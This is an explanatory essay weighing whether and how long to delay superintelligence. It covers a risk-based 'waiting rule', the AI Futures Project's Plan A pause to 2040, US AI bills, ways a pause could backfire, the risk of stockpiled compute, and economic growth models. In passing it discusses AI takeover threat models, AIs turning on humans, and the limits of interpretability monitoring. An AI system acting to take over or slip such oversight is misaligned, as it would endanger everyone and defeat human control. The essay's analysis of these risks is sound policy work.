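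Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in a December update on the team's priorities, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's internal workings and shifted to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

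These findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over in their experiments, while Lindsey described what usually happens. Researchers can now measure which methods carry over and improve them. This matters for the waiting rule because it gives some reason to expect the risk to fall with more work, but it doesn't show whether the same methods would work on a system much more capable than its testers.

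*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* also gives some evidence about how much of the work AI could take over. In it, OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These were ordinary research tasks at an AI company, and most of them have results that someone can check. Progress on them will shorten the time to superintelligence whether or not AI is equally good at alignment research.

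People who work on existential risk also disagree about this. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on the subject in early 2026. In memos and discussions, they debated how well alignment was going and whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent, with a range of 5 to 95 percent. One commenter objected that the organizers had chosen both the attendees and the recommended essays from one cluster of opinion.

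If launching today carries the median risk of 25 percent and the background hazard is 0.2 percent a year, a ten-year delay has to bring the launch risk below about 23 percent to be worthwhile. With the 2.5 percent hazard for people now alive, it has to bring the risk below about 4 percent. Someone who takes the impersonal view can therefore support a long delay while being quite pessimistic about alignment research, but someone who takes the person-affecting view would have to expect much faster progress.

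### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario of a delay from 2030 to 2040. It describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, AI development continues during the delay instead of halting for ten years. The two countries agree in the late 2020s to move all AI chips to data centers that both can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of capability step by step until the mid-2030s, when they stop at AIs that outperform top human experts. Those AIs spend several years on alignment and other problems before anyone builds superintelligence. So much of the extra time comes when the plan's supporters expect research to be most productive.

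Kokotajlo describes four principles behind the deal: gain time, make AI research transparent, spread access to AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

He thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on us under current conditions. If governments adopted Plan A, he would still put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. If we take 50 percent as the risk without the plan, a ten-year wait is worthwhile even with a 2.5 percent risk of dying each year. A person alive today would have about a 66 percent chance of living to see a safe launch, compared with 50 percent without the wait.

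The fall from 50 to 15 percent is an estimate for the whole plan, which includes inspections, transparency and limits on secret projects as well as a ten-year delay. The delay alone might reduce the risk much less. The scenario's authors also give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. On these numbers, raising that chance by ten percentage points would reduce the overall risk by about 3.5 points.

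According to Axios' *First look*, the plan is meant to address alignment as well as worries that governments will have too little time to respond, that a few companies or countries will gain too much power, and that many people will lose their jobs. AI labor is a poor substitute for calendar time in solving these other problems. Kokotajlo points out that AIs may think 100 times as fast as people, but societies can change only as fast as people come to terms with new ideas. By 2037 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs and the rest live on a dividend from AI production. Voters and legislatures would need years to agree on such a system.

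*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* makes the related argument that if superintelligence arrives later, the final stage of AI progress will probably be slower too. That would make it easier for institutions to respond well, so the future could be better even if the chance of an AI takeover stayed the same. Someone who rejects Dichotomy has this additional reason to want a delay.

Astral Codex Ten also gives reasons why the plan doesn't propose waiting fifty years. One is that agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might also be able to build superintelligence in secret after a decade or more, and cheaper training would eventually allow small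 laboratories to do the same. The danger from war and engineered diseases would also continue.

We can extend the waiting rule to include the risk that an agreement to delay collapses. In the first example, with a background hazard of 0.2 percent, the best wait was about 27 years. Suppose the agreement has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse starts a race that humanity has an even chance of surviving. The best wait is then about eight and a half years, with a launch risk of 13 percent. The best delay can therefore be much longer when it is easy to maintain than when it depends on rivals continuing to cooperate.

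### Laws and smaller steps

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American work. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. In August, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for pacing American AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

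No American law yet limits how fast AI capabilities may grow. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on capability growth, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

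A rule about release doesn't necessarily slow development. A company waiting for approval could keep training its next model and use the unreleased one for research. The public would get the benefits later, but the most dangerous work could continue unless the regulator also controlled what happened inside the company. Limits on the growth of capabilities are closer to the delay that the waiting rule describes.

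At the other end of the range, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could develop it safely. Its authors don't expect governments to sign the treaty soon, and they describe stages by which countries could build up to it.

### How a pause can backfire

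Everything so far assumes that someone can choose the launch date without making the launch more dangerous. Bostrom doubts this, and the 2026 paper lists many ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm.

A pause might move research to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. If it had an exemption for national security, armed forces might take over the most advanced projects and run them with less openness and more attention to destructive uses. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the American government might simply seize the AI companies, and that the scenario neglects this outcome despite strong political reasons for it.

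A campaign to pause AI development could also backfire. If a pause came too early, the public might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good. If nobody heeded the warnings and no disaster followed, those who gave them would lose credibility. The campaign might also lead AI companies to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers, or turn some supporters towards violence.

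A pause might also be hard to end. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water, which a swimmer may keep putting off. Officials could keep postponing the launch, and if they were usually healthy and middle-aged, each generation of them might have its own reasons to wait. Meanwhile, the measures used to enforce the pause could make the world more authoritarian.

How likely these problems are depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause could currently last only a few months, though. A national moratorium could last longer but carries more risk of militarization and bad regulation. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave fewer places for secret work, but might become permanent.

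Bostrom doesn't estimate the chance of any of these failures. In an invented example, humanity has a 70 percent chance of success with no pause, 80 percent with a pause that works and 50 percent with one that backfires. The pause is then worth trying if it has less than a one in three chance of backfiring. The list therefore isn't an argument against every pause, but supporters need a design that avoids the worst failures as well as a reason to think more time would help.

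Under the deal that supporters of Plan A propose, each country would regulate its own companies, so no world regulator would be necessary. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The economy roughly doubles every year in the scenario, so people wouldn't have to give up economic growth. As AI-assisted medicine improved during the pause, fewer people would die waiting, which on the person-affecting view would justify a longer wait.

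The growth figures may be too high. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the scenario's limits on robots would slow the economy significantly, with each permit costing about $200,000 in 2032. It also predicts that these limits would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because equal limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already had. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a generally favorable review, says the growth forecasts seem too optimistic, but the reviewer thinks the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller.

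### Stockpiled chips

A pause can increase later risk if the means of building superintelligence keep improving during it. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to the 2040 proposal. The proposed deal stops software progress from about 2030, but computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their successors, would be about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power.

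An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (about 25 times as fast), and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that researchers would know of forbidden software methods that a defector could use almost immediately. This could make the pause unstable and its failure more dangerous. If a rival could gain a decisive lead within a week, a government that suspected cheating would be tempted to move first.

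The AI Futures Project anticipated part of this problem. If the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centers built since signing it, so any new race would start from roughly the old level of computing power. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". But a government that expected a race would have a strong reason to keep its chips, so each side would need a reliable way to destroy the other's. Destroying chips also wouldn't erase what researchers had learned about software during the pause.

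A small secret project is less worrying. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the same relationship between computing power and speed holds, an intelligence explosion that would have taken those laboratories a year would take the secret project about eleven years, which roughly matches Astral Codex Ten's figure of more than a decade. The main danger is therefore an open breakdown, in which countries use their large, declared data centers to build superintelligence.

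*Plan A by AI 2040* gives another reply, that the speed of an intelligence explosion may not be a major cause of risk. This is most convincing if researchers have solved alignment before the deal collapses, since they could then use the solution in the race. If they haven't, an explosion that lasts a day gives nobody time to notice a problem and stop. A pause that ends early could leave humanity worse off than no pause, even if a pause until 2040 would have been a great success.

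Negotiators could reduce this danger by limiting the production of chips as well as their use. This would slow economic growth, and it would slow safety progress during the pause because the AIs would have less computing power for alignment research. But it would also make the disaster smaller if the pause failed, so the better option depends on how likely the deal is to last.

### Growth as a way through danger

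Some economists have argued that slower progress can increase total risk by keeping civilization in a dangerous period for longer. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, as Bostrom summarizes it, faster growth may raise near-term risk, but it also makes civilization rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. Aschenbrenner later developed the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

If civilization has to get through 50 years with a 0.5 percent risk of destruction each year, its total risk is about 22 percent. If it grew twice as fast and got through the same stages in 25 years, the total would be about 12 percent. Slowing everything down would raise the total.

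Faster progress lowers the total risk only if the danger depends on how long civilization spends at each stage. If the danger comes from each new invention, people who progress twice as fast meet dangerous inventions twice as often. The yearly risk is then 1 percent for 25 years, and the total is still 22 percent. If they also have less time to prepare for each invention, going faster raises the total. Superintelligence is this second kind of danger to the extent that the risk comes from launching it.

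In the economist Charles Jones's model, by contrast, a society uses AI to grow faster but runs a constant yearly risk of extinction as long as it does so. Jones works out how long the society should continue. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose, for example, that each year of using AI makes people permanently 10 percent richer and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a year of life at today's standard is worth 6 units, and that being 10 percent richer adds 0.1. At first, the growth is worth the risk, because the gain of 0.1 is larger than the expected loss of 0.06 (1 percent of 6).

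If each further 10 percent rise keeps adding 0.1 units, people should continue for 40 years. Life is then worth 10 units a year, so a 1 percent risk of losing it cancels the gain. By that point, they have accepted a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. If a 10 percent rise is instead worth only half as much to people who are twice as rich, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

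Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does when people get richer. This brings the model close to Bostrom's person-affecting calculations, in which longer lives account for most of the benefit.

In a 2016 paper, Jones concluded that as societies get richer, they value additional safety more than additional consumption, so it can be best for them to restrain growth or direct research towards saving lives. Aschenbrenner uses the same preference for safety to argue that growth eventually makes civilization safer. So the economic models lead to different conclusions about whether faster growth is better, even when they start from similar assumptions about what people want.

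Supporters of a slowdown can accept Aschenbrenner's reasoning and still want to delay superintelligence. They would let the rest of the economy grow and spend the proceeds on pandemic defenses, war prevention and alignment research. If that worked, the background hazard would fall while launching superintelligence became safer, and under the waiting rule both changes would favor a longer wait. But if holding back AI also held back most of that growth, the pause would leave civilization exposed to its other dangers for longer, with fewer resources to deal with them.
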